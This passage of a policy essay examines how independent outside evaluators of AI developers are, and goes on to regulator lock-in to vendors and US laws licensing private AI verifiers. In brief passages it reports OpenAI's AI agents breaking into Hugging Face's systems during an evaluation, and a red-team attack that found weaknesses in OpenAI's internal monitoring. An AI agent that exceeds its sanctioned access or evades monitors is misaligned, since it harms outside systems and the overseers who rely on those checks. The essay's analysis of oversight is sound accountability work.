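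Apollo's contact with those employees is limited too. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the evaluators must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone who approaches them without its advance approval. An employee with a complaint might well keep quiet as a result. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four organisations could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that talking to staff helps evaluators "find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

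Under the protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company can also ask evaluators to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's September principles for outside assessors had included time to fix problems before they become public. Delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but less so for a judgement that a training run was too risky, because OpenAI may have finished the next run before the judgement is published.

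### How much Anthropic redacted

On 5 November, METR published two documents on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. If models did most of that research, they might improve faster than anyone could check them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and said it aimed to remove details that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, say where they depended on redacted evidence, and include a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

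Anthropic's reason deserves some weight, because a report that sped up its competitors would increase the danger METR was studying. Still, outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning without the evidence. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, has argued that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, but nobody outside Anthropic could repeat most of this assessment.

METR had a better experience with a similar arrangement earlier in the year, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR (2026) explained that each company could approve which non-public evidence appeared, but had no editorial control. Apart from exceptions marked in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. A company with a broad right to redact can therefore remove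 very little of the evidence or most of it, and the evaluator finds out which only after it has done the work.

The right to read confidential material and comment on it still produced something useful. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. A reader could as easily have taken this to mean 1.3 as almost two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the confidential version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording.

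### Access can do the work of a fee

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank cannot expel the government supervisors who work in its offices.

Under the inequality given earlier, an evaluator that hopes to see the next model can soften its report, just as one that hopes for future fees can, but the influence of access doesn't appear on an invoice. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, and have not settled the details. Transluce may therefore be writing its first report while it negotiates access for the second.

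Developers can also weaken an evaluation without ending it. Four months is a fair amount of time for Apollo's six staff, but according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Nightingale's researchers warned that Apollo might not be able to reach a definitive answer. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had called for employee-level access, arguing that tests on finished models could not have caught problems that arise earlier in development.

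Apollo made its complaint in public while the pilot was under way. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. Transluce will go further by listing the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. These rights do not let evaluators force a developer to grant access, but they make it harder for the developer to present a narrow review as a thorough one.

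Developers have some legitimate reasons to be cautious about granting access. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its systems. It believed they had obtained no sensitive information. But an evaluator that held an unreleased model or its training records would be a much more valuable target.

A well-known evaluator also has some power. Dario Amodei named METR as an example when he pledged to admit embedded evaluators, so expelling it would make Anthropic's promise look less credible. METR also works with several developers and can continue if one drops it. A small evaluator with one developer and few readers would have much less protection.

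### The evaluators' own conditions

On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what embedded evaluators need. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some signatories work for organisations that do such evaluations, among them METR and Transluce, so they were partly proposing terms for their own work.

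The signatories say that to keep evaluators independent, developers should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make their payment depend on the findings. By this standard, Accenture's sales of Claude would disqualify it from evaluating Anthropic. The signatories also say evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest.

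The signatories don't object to ordinary fees, but these can also encourage favourable reports. Pollution auditors in Gujarat knew that a harsh report could lose them the next year's work, even without a contract that tied their pay to a favourable one. The letter partly addresses this by asking for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering finding, though it doesn't say who should provide the money.

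The signatories also want each developer to give access to several evaluators with different expertise, and to let them explain where they disagree. OpenAI gave access to four, but the initial assessments all concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. A specialist in discrimination or consumer harm might ask other questions.

The letter would allow redactions to evaluators' publications only through a time-limited process and to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. The two developers have broader rights to remove non-public information, which could include embarrassing facts that fall outside those categories. The signatories also want evaluators to have direct contact with the developer's board. Transluce's agreement largely provides this, because Transluce can take an unresolved dispute directly to the Safety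 and Security Committee.

Finally, they want evaluators to have the same access as the developer's highly privileged staff, including private conversations with employees. METR's access at Anthropic comes closest to this, while Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

### What AEF-1 leaves out

The Forum also has a formal standard, AEF-1, with a checklist that evaluators fill in. The standard requires that the developer not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator. It also requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, and on the checklist they state whether any of their staff work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation.

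Bak-Coleman in effect objects that asking about employment "at the same time" misses someone who left the developer last month or is about to join it. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman found that one of METR's evaluators had discussed a job with Anthropic, yet METR could correctly answer "no" to the question. A researcher who had recently left OpenAI also contributed to METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, and the checklist did not mention this.

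The first example also counts in METR's favour, since Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from METR's own disclosures. A scrupulous evaluator can disclose more than the checklist requires, but a minimum standard ought to cover less scrupulous ones too. It would be easy to add a question to the checklist about jobs, consulting and offers in the past few years. OpenAI's protocols for its pilots already include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which are a common way to limit moves between an examiner and the company it examined.

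AEF-1's ban on control applies only to the developer under examination. Anthropic could therefore control an evaluator of OpenAI's models without breaking that clause, although the evaluator would have to disclose any shares Anthropic owned. Goodfire is a relevant case because Anthropic has held a stake in it, though the public announcements do not say whether Anthropic still does or has any control. When American heart associations write medical guidelines, a panel member with ties to a competitor can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

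The standard covers shares held by a spouse or dependant, but Bak-Coleman considers it too lenient about other relatives, friends and colleagues. Such ties are a practical problem because the field is small. METR acknowledged, in a passage Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it worked from a shared research centre that also hosted some of those companies' employees. Gyges thinks a financial auditor with comparable ties would often have to withdraw.

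### Donors and a small circle of staff

Most of the Forum's twelve member organisations belong to a larger network that grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with donations and has put large sums into preventing AI catastrophes. Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. One METR board member, for example, was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who heads the Forum member Guidelight, advised OpenAI and later worked for a philanthropic organisation in the network.

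Bak-Coleman applies METR's own test for a conflict of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less after learning all the details. Bak-Coleman suggests that if oil company shareholders funded charities that funded pollution inspectors, few people would accept the inspectors as independent just because the money came through a nonprofit.

The comparison is fair about public trust, but it does not establish which way these donors would push evaluators. A donor with AI shares gains from reassuring reports, but may also donate out of a sincere fear of catastrophe and be more impressed by alarming ones. An evaluator could therefore be too lenient about a company's conduct and too gloomy about the technology, or the two pressures could partly cancel out. Bak-Coleman's network shows who has ties to whom, but testing for bias would require comparing the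 evaluators' findings with those of people outside the network.

Bak-Coleman wrote a second essay because people involved with the Forum had responded to the first by pointing to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman also expected them to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. Selling shares removes a financial interest, but friendships and career hopes remain. Even the open letter describes AEF-1 as only a beginning.

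The shared background matters most if regulators want evaluators to check one another. METR, Apollo and Transluce may agree because they are right, or because their staff learned the same methods and worry about the same dangers. A university or government team with different funding would be a more useful check than another evaluator with the same background.

### Reports that developers did not want

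The best reply to these criticisms is that METR has repeatedly published findings a developer would dislike. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, and judged the evidence inadequate (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought showed little, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and other newer evidence. Anthropic was expecting to revise its report, and METR published its original review alongside an updated one so readers could see what it had thought before the changes.

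In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. On 28 July, METR listed the questions that an outside investigation of such incidents should answer and the access it might need. In August, METR published its brief investigation of how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. METR's president, Chris Painter, then gave the US Senate written testimony about the incident and similar risks across the industry.

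The subject was awkward for OpenAI because, as NPR reported, details of the attack had alarmed people across the AI field. OpenAI nonetheless kept working with METR. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI signed its agreement for METR's embedded assessment the next month.

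But the break-in was already public when METR investigated it, and OpenAI was under pressure to explain it. Expelling METR afterwards would have looked like an attempt to hide something. A harder test is whether an evaluator will reveal a problem that outsiders do not know about and the developer would prefer to keep quiet.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. METR needed Anthropic's confidential data to make that assessment, and it published the disagreement while its staff were still working in Anthropic's offices.

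## Registers and case systems run by suppliers: how regulators get locked in

A public agency can become as dependent on a supplier for its own records as METR was on Anthropic for the confidential data it needed to check the company's claims. Michigan's unemployment agency said its case system was slow to change because it depended on its vendor. American financial regulators require filers to identify securities with codes that a private company licenses. Neither supplier tests AI, but AI regulators are starting to buy similar services, and lock-in can take a decade or more to become obvious.

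### Where lock-in comes from

Lock-in often starts with how a supplier stores data. *Into the Unknown* (2026) describes a government agency that paid a vendor to run online advertisements and wanted to audit whether they reached some groups less than others. The agency could not do the audit because the vendor owned the data on who had responded, kept no documentation and released data only through individual support requests. The agency has since written a schema that specifies what data it will request from future vendors and how it will store them.

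A right to export data may not be enough to prevent lock-in. Suppose a regulator's register links each AI system to its earlier versions, incident reports and correspondence. Exporting the entries to a spreadsheet would preserve the text but could lose the links, which a new supplier would then have to rebuild.

Staff expertise can also tie an agency to a supplier. Staff learn one product's screens and workarounds, and the agency may stop hiring people who could do the job another way. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), which concerns American food benefits, notes that few companies can work with governments' old computer systems, so suppliers face little pressure to compete on performance. According to *Fairness Theatre* (2026), when universities buy software to predict which students will struggle, the vendor understands the model and the university understands its students, but their contract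 keeps them from combining that knowledge.

Regulators also become dependent on a supplier when it keeps a test's questions or scoring rules secret, because they cannot rerun the test without them. Idaho used a private company's assessment in deciding how much Medicaid support disabled residents received. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state and the company both fought to keep the scoring booklet secret, although residents needed it to challenge errors. A judge ordered them to disclose the assessment and have it tested. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes a dispute over a simpler tool that a government had built itself. After the court found a due process violation, the tool's challengers got nearly complete access to it, including its training data and the weight of each variable.

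AI tests have a better reason for secrecy, but a regulator can still keep its own confidential copy. Even with a copy, changing the test can make new results hard to compare with old ones. Suppose three models scored 40, 50 and 60 per cent on an old test and 25, 35 and 45 per cent on a new one. A regulator that had set its danger threshold at 60 could reasonably move it to 45. If the old vendor had left with its questions and developers had withdrawn the old models, nobody could run both tests on the same models, and the regulator would have to guess the new threshold. The 15-point gap might also change for stronger models, which matter most to the regulator.

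Dependence on a supplier is hardest to end when it is written into law. If a rule requires thousands of companies to report using one supplier's codes, the regulator cannot switch suppliers without making all those companies change their systems.

This lock-in lets the current supplier charge more than its rivals. If switching costs *S* and the next contract lasts *n* years, the supplier can charge up to *S* ÷ *n* more per year than an equally good rival before the regulator would save money by switching. In an invented example, a rival would run a register for €700,000 a year for three years, and switching would cost €1.2 million. The current supplier could charge almost €1.1 million a year and keep the contract. If good documentation and a tested export cut the switching cost to €300,000, the supplier could charge no more than €800,000 a year.

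### Michigan's unemployment agency

In October 2013, Michigan replaced a 30-year-old mainframe with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which collects unemployment taxes from employers and pays benefits to workers. The state hoped for better service, more accurate data and lower operating costs, according to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017). The main supplier was FAST Enterprises, an American company that sells software to governments.

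MiDAS compared workers' claims with employers' filings and federal databases, then sent multiple-choice questionnaires to people whose records did not match. Bridge Michigan reported that it was designed to operate without human oversight. Of more than 22,000 fraud findings later reviewed, 93 per cent involved no fraud, according to *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*.

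The state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action covering about 3,000 people. A federal judge allowed a separate case to proceed against FAST and another contractor, CSG Government Solutions, as the Detroit Free Press reported in *Judge* (2021). That case ended in 2023 with a $180,000 settlement for four people. The state therefore paid most of the legal bill, although a class action by all the claimants might have cost the contractors far more.

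Lock-in made the system harder to change after the false accusations, though it did not cause them. In a reply to state auditors (*Fraud and Investigation Activities*, 2023), Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency blamed an aging system and "vendor dependence" for its slow response to necessary changes. When a court ordered the agency to halt some collections from claimants, it needed the vendor's developers to help change the system. The changes took the agency and its vendor most of a year and affected more than 1.8 million claimants.

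Other delays had several causes. In December 2023, MiDAS still could not impose the required fraud penalties on claims under the federal pandemic programmes, which had begun in 2020. The agency had requested that change in June 2022, but the request was still in legal review, a delay that is hard to blame on FAST.

The agency's overseers also needed information from the system. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said in *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context, reforms* (2023) that it had worked with state auditors for 19 months to provide it. A complicated audit of pandemic spending could take that long with any software, and the agency did not blame FAST for the time it took. But the agency gave easier access to its own data as one reason for buying a replacement.

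In November 2022 the agency chose Deloitte to supply that replacement, a $78 million system called uFACTS. The agency's director expected the changeover to take two years once the contract was final. In *Unemployment agency balances legal duty with support for claimants*, her successor, Palmer (2025), gave the launch date as summer 2026, more than three and a half years after the agency chose Deloitte. The agency had to keep MiDAS running while it designed the new system. Legislators heard in March 2026 that the modernisation was still under way, according to News From The States (2026).

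Deloitte's staff had been helping the agency's fraud investigators since July 2020. That experience probably helped Deloitte design uFACTS, and may also have given it an advantage over other bidders. Michigan calls uFACTS an "open system". It could test this by having another company export and read all the data while Deloitte is still under contract.

Michigan also uses AI to help process food benefit applications. In Route Fifty's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), law professor Michele Gilman says that officials must remain accountable and cannot simply answer that "our vendor screwed up". But officials who cannot change the software without the vendor have limited ways to fix errors.

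### CUSIP and the cost of a compulsory number

A CUSIP is a nine-character code that identifies a share or bond. Nearly all North American securities have one. The American Bankers Association owns the system, and the data company FactSet runs it through CUSIP Global Services. FactSet bought that business in 2022 for $1.925 billion from S&P Global, which owns the S&P credit rating agency.

Financial firms use CUSIPs to settle trades and combine data from different sources. Regulators' forms make the codes harder to avoid. Large investment managers, for example, must list their shareholdings every quarter on the SEC's Form 13F, with a CUSIP for each security. Switching to the international code, the ISIN, does not remove the dependence, because an American security's ISIN contains its CUSIP. Apple's CUSIP is 037833100 and its ISIN is US0378331005.

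Many firms receive CUSIP codes in data they buy from other companies, but CUSIP Global Services expects them to buy a licence from it too. *As legal letters fly, Cusip licensing debate rolls on* describes a letter in which FactSet threatened to turn off a broker-dealer's access to the codes unless it signed a licence. Without the codes, a firm would struggle to match its prices, trades and filings, even if it still had the rest of the data.

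The European Commission challenged these fees under competition law. S&P then ran the business and was the only organisation that could issue ISINs for American securities. In 2009 the Commission reached the preliminary view that S&P was charging unfairly high prices for their use in Europe. In November 2011 it accepted binding commitments from S&P without ruling that the company had broken the law. S&P agreed to stop charging European firms that got the numbers through other data suppliers. It also agreed to sell a basic feed for $15,000 a year to those suppliers and to firms that wanted the numbers directly. In 2024, lawyers suing over CUSIP in the United States said that firms operating only in Europe still did not have to pay these licence fees.

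The American lawsuits began in 2022, when three financial firms accused S&P, FactSet and the bankers' association of using a false copyright claim to maintain a monopoly over the use of CUSIPs. The firms argue that nobody can copyright a serial number. The bankers' association claims copyright in the database as a whole, which contains more than 60 types of information on more than 26 million securities.

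In June 2022 the judge declined to decide early whether Cusip numbers can be copyrighted, according to WatersTechnology's *Federal court denies motion for early judgement on Cusip numbers’ copyrightability*. She later let most of the case continue, and in 2026 she let it proceed as a class action, according to WatersTechnology's *Federal court moves to certify class in Cusip antitrust suit*. The plaintiffs had asked for a class of everyone who paid S&P or FactSet a licence fee for the codes under a subscription or distribution agreement, MLex's *Plaintiffs seek class certification in US antitrust case* (2025) reports. The court has not yet decided whether the fees were lawful.

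Keeping codes accurate costs money because staff must check new securities, give each a unique number and update the records when companies merge or change their names. However, issuers already pay when they request a CUSIP, so charging everyone who later uses the number is not the only way to fund the work.

The Financial Data Transparency Act of 2022 gave US regulators a chance to reduce this dependence. It told nine federal agencies to set common data standards and to choose non-proprietary identifiers where practicable. In 2024 the agencies proposed the Financial Instrument Global Identifier (FIGI), an open code that Bloomberg developed and anyone can use without a licence fee. WatersTechnology's *Regulators recommend Figi over Cusip, Isin for reporting in FDTA proposal* called the choice "another contentious battle" over identifiers.

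The agencies dropped FIGI from the final rule in June 2026. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, reports that commenters disagreed widely about its usefulness, benefits and costs. A regulator also cannot simply replace CUSIPs with FIGIs, because a share has a single CUSIP but can have several FIGIs, including a separate one for each trading venue.

Data Foundation's *Financial Data Transparency Act FDTA Final Rule* notes that the agencies did not choose CUSIP or ISIN as the common standard either. The foundation had wanted them to accept FIGI alongside the existing codes. Individual agencies can still adopt identifiers that the joint rule leaves out, according to Reg Report's *Rule finalizes data standards for information collected by agencies under 2022 law* (2026). But the joint rule does not itself change any reporting requirement (SEC, 2026), so CUSIP remains on the forms that already require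 it.

An optional alternative does little to reduce fees while the old code is still required. Since 2023, the SEC has let investment managers add FIGIs to Form 13F, but they must still supply CUSIPs. The SEC would have to accept either code, at least during a transition, and publish a free table matching the two to weaken the lock-in, though the copyright dispute could make publishing the table difficult.

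AI regulators will need a number for each model and version to match test results with incident reports and register entries. They could avoid a similar dispute by issuing the numbers themselves before a private system becomes standard.

### Who runs the AI registers

Helsinki and Amsterdam opened public AI registers in September 2020, built with Saidot, a Finnish company that sells software for managing AI risks. The entries described in plain language what each system did, what data it used and how people supervised it. One entry covered how Amsterdam used AI to check parked cars.

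The registers started with only a few systems. Two researchers on digital welfare, Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen, argued that such limited lists could make a city's use of AI look better governed than it was. Their objection was to what the cities chose to disclose, so it would apply equally to a register on the cities' own servers. There is little evidence on how many residents have used the registers, or whether anyone has successfully challenged a decision because of an entry.

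There is also no sign that Saidot locked in either city. The registers had so few entries that city staff could have retyped them into a new system within days. Lock-in is a more serious concern when a register holds thousands of entries with years of changes, or when other agencies' software depends on its numbering.

The Dutch government chose to run its own national algorithm register, which it opened in December 2022. The EU's AI Act similarly requires the European Commission to set up and maintain the database of high-risk systems. California will have to decide whether to do the same when it builds its register of AI auditors.

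Public control of a register protects the record but does not make it complete. Canada's federal government publishes a register of the AI systems its agencies use or are developing, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) examines what that register reveals, omits and obscures. A register, whoever hosts it, also cannot replace the separate impact assessment that Canadian agencies must complete for automated decision systems. That assessment covers effects on people's rights and the fairness of decisions.

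### Monitoring software and suppliers' evidence

There is little evidence that AI regulators have become locked into commercial monitoring software. The main customers for AI compliance dashboards are companies that want to track their own systems. Financial supervisors have bought monitoring software for longer, but little systematic evidence shows how many could replace their suppliers.

Ontario's government is introducing a service that uses facial recognition to verify people's identities before they register for online services. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found that the responsible ministry had not addressed gaps in the vendor's test reports. This is evidence of weak checking, not necessarily of lock-in, since the ministry may have been able to demand more tests or change supplier. But an agency that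 comes to rely on a vendor's reports may not develop the skills to do its own testing.

Dependence can also grow without a new purchase. *Fairness Theatre* warns that subscriptions, donations and small purchases can bring AI features into existing systems without triggering a review. A regulator might buy a dashboard to store companies' reports and later receive an update that ranks the companies by risk. If inspectors followed the ranking, the vendor would help decide whom they investigated, even though nobody at the agency had agreed to delegate that choice.

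### Inspect, a public alternative

The UK's AI Security Institute built its own software for testing models, called Inspect, and released it as open source in May 2024. In an Inspect test, a dataset supplies the questions or tasks, a "solver" puts them to the model and can give it tools such as a web browser, and a "scorer" marks the result. Inspect also keeps a log, so a second team can see what the model did at each step as well as its final score.

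METR, Apollo Research, Epoch AI and the American government's testing centre have used Inspect, which makes it easier for them to share tests and hire one another's engineers. Its licence lets anyone copy, change or sell the code, so if the British government abandoned Inspect, users could keep running it, though they would have to find people to maintain it. When OpenAI closed its own evaluation product, users had to move to something else.

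Open software removes only part of a regulator's dependence. Inspect gives a regulator neither access to unreleased models nor the confidential biology questions it might need. The institute buys some tests from outside suppliers, but because it controls the software that runs them, it can replace a supplier without replacing everything else.

### Who will own the EU's tests

The European Commission's AI Office relies more on contractors, such as FAR.AI's consortium for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Under the Commission's usual terms for service contracts, the EU owns what a contractor creates for it and gets a licence to older material included in the work.

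If FAR.AI's contract follows those terms, the AI Office can give the consortium's new tests to another contractor when the three-year contract ends. SecureBio, one of the partners, would keep ownership of its existing virology test, so the Office's use of that test would depend on the licence. A useful licence would let the Office keep running the test after the contract ended, see the answers and pass both to a new contractor. If the licence covered only the consortium's own use, the Office could have a threshold based on a test it could no longer run.

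Ownership also does not give the Office the contractors' expertise. Some answers need a virologist to mark them, and the people who wrote a test know which questions are ambiguous. Before the contract expires, the Office could check its independence by asking its staff to repeat an old assessment without the contractors' help. If they couldn't reproduce the score, the Office would still have time to get the missing instructions or train more people.

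### When buying is still the better choice

Governments can also get locked into their own systems. Michigan bought MiDAS to replace a 30-year-old mainframe. A supplier can spread the cost of security fixes and improvements across many customers, while a public agency has to pay for them from its own budget. AI tests also need frequent updating, because models soon answer nearly every question on an old test correctly, and their scores no longer distinguish them.

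Public control does not prevent harmful mistakes either. Gilman (2026) discusses Michigan alongside the Dutch child benefit scandal and Australia's Robodebt, in which governments used their own automated systems to pursue people for money many of them did not owe.

Canada's Phoenix payroll system, which left many civil servants with the wrong pay, was a commercial product that IBM had adapted for the government, though supporters of buying cite it among failed public software projects. Vendor support for Phoenix could end as early as 2036, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *From Phoenix to Dayforce*. The government had planned to replace it by 2034, which left little room for delay, and has since chosen an earlier date.

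Phoenix's replacement, from Dayforce, is also a commercial product. In a transcript on openparliament.ca, an MP complains that a contract first put at 57 million Canadian dollars had grown to 350 million and then to 565 million. Canada's Auditor General, Karen Hogan, began her reply by qualifying those figures. Phoenix is therefore weak evidence for either buying or building. It is better evidence that a government should start planning its exit from a system long before support runs out.

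Brundage and colleagues also make a political argument for private auditors, that they prevent any one institution from controlling all AI oversight. This argument supports having several suppliers rather than relying on one that the government cannot replace, because that company would hold much of the power they want to disperse.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) recommends that governments require audit rights, portable systems and access to data in their contracts, and says they may need to build AI for core public functions themselves. Small agencies may lack the bargaining power to get such terms alone. *Into the Unknown* suggests that local agencies could combine their advertising budgets to get better support from large platforms. Regulators could similarly combine their budgets when dealing with suppliers of AI tests.

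Some vendors will refuse strict terms. In 2005, North Carolina required makers of electronic voting machines to deposit their source code with an approved third party. Diebold Election Systems fought the requirement in court and then left the state, as *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts. Losing a supplier is inconvenient, but a regulator that sets such terms before signing a contract can still choose another supplier.

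## Licensed private verifiers in American law

A government can set terms for private examiners through a licence as well as a contract. In 2026 California, Connecticut and Illinois passed laws on private bodies that assess AI, and members of Congress proposed another. Much of this legislation draws on a theory in which the government decides how safe AI must be and licensed verifiers compete to check whether it meets that standard. None of the three states has yet set the required level of safety itself, and all three let developers choose who examines them.

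### The theory of regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls the theory "regulatory markets" and developed it partly with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. Under it, AI developers would have to buy oversight from private regulators, which the government would license and hold to its safety goals. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, compares his version, "private governance", to bank supervision. Fathom turned Ball's version into a model bill, according to the AI Frontiers essay *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) republished. Most of the new laws call the licensed bodies independent verification organizations, or IVOs.

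Suppose a state decided that no chatbot may give an amateur meaningful help in making a pathogen. One verifier might run trials with volunteers, while another might study how people use the chatbot after its release. A developer could hire either, and the state would withdraw the licence of a verifier that kept approving dangerous models. Supporters expect this to work better than detailed rules because legislators understand the technology less well than developers do, and fixed rules soon go out of date. Verifiers work more closely with the technology, and competition gives them a reason to improve their methods.

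The state still has to define the outcome precisely enough to measure it, and notice when a verifier fails to deliver it. Otherwise, verifiers would compete mainly to please developers.

### How California's SB 813 lost its liability shield

Under the original version of California's SB 813, the state's Attorney General would have designated private organisations to certify AI models, and developers who used these organisations would have received legal protection. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim could show otherwise. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that legislators dropped this presumption when they rewrote the bill around a new state commission. The commission was in the bill by January 2026, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

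Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026 without its liability shield, although the AI Frontiers essay reports that the whole bill failed. The signed text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI, so a jury can weigh the audit against other evidence. The clause refers only to an audit having taken place, not to its result, so a developer might try to benefit from an audit that went badly. The victim's lawyers would presumably ask to see the findings.

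The commission was also removed from the bill. In the version before the Assembly in July, it would have included the Attorney General and representatives of workers and civil society, and published minimum and advanced safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the commission's seven members could not know enough about healthcare, finance, infrastructure and every other field that uses AI (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026)).

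Under the signed law, the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to write criteria for designating verifiers. It must draw on existing standards, including those that AI companies publish, and each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. The agency must also convene working groups, but the only members the law specifically requires are AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Consumer and labour groups are on a separate list of people the agency consults "as appropriate". The agency can also invite them to the working groups, but the law does not guarantee a place to the people AI might harm.

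The framework is voluntary for developers and takes effect on 1 January, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Verifiers must report every year on their methods, governance and any relevant changes in their funding, but they don't have to report their findings.

### California's register of auditors

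A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors in California. Starting in 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls that state law requires for AI systems. The law does not require anyone to buy such an audit. In July 2026, the Assembly committee's staff noted that California had never enacted a requirement for independent AI audits, despite many attempts. An early version of the state's 2025 law on advanced AI would have required one every year, but legislators removed the requirement.

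Business groups had objected to compulsory audits partly on the grounds that the auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and that nothing governed auditors' conduct. The register addresses this objection. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the framework was a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out the independence rules for auditors. An auditor cannot accept an audit if it has a financial, business or employment tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement, although a reasonable fee alone does not count. It cannot audit its own work, or assign someone who was responsible for the same subject at the company within the past 12 months. Auditors also cannot negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version would have barred them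 from taking one for a year afterwards, but now they could apply as soon as the audit ends.

These rules might disqualify Accenture because of its joint business with Anthropic, depending on how the agency interprets them. But the rules apply only to audits of compliance with state law, so they probably would not cover most of Accenture's current work inside Anthropic.

The auditor gives its report to the company, which does not have to publish it. The report must list anything the auditor could not examine. The auditor must keep its evidence for ten years, which could help an investigator after an accident. The public can report misconduct, and auditors may not punish employees who report it. The state expected an earlier version of the register to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

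### Connecticut lets verifiers propose the acceptable risk

Connecticut will test the idea in a small pilot from October 2027 to March 2031, under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026). The Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five verifiers, and developers can choose whether to use them.

According to the official analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), each prospective verifier names the risks it will assess, proposes how much risk is acceptable, and chooses the measurements and targets. The state then approves or rejects its application. Fathom instead described these verifiers as checking AI products against safety standards set by the state.

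One verifier might propose that a chatbot is safe enough if it mishandles no more than one in 1,000 conversations about self-harm, and another might propose one in 100. The department could reject the looser target, but no rule mentioned in the analysis would require this. If the department approved both, a developer could choose the verifier with the looser target.

Under the first version of the pilot, in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), the department would have signed an agreement with each verifier that set minimum standards for verification. In the replacement, each verifier sets those standards itself, according to the official analysis.

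Connecticut limits the legal benefit of verification more tightly. A developer can use its verification as evidence only in private lawsuits over injury or property damage, and only for a harm that the verifier was approved to assess. The developer loses that right if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored a required correction. Verification is no defence when the Attorney General or a state agency brings a case.

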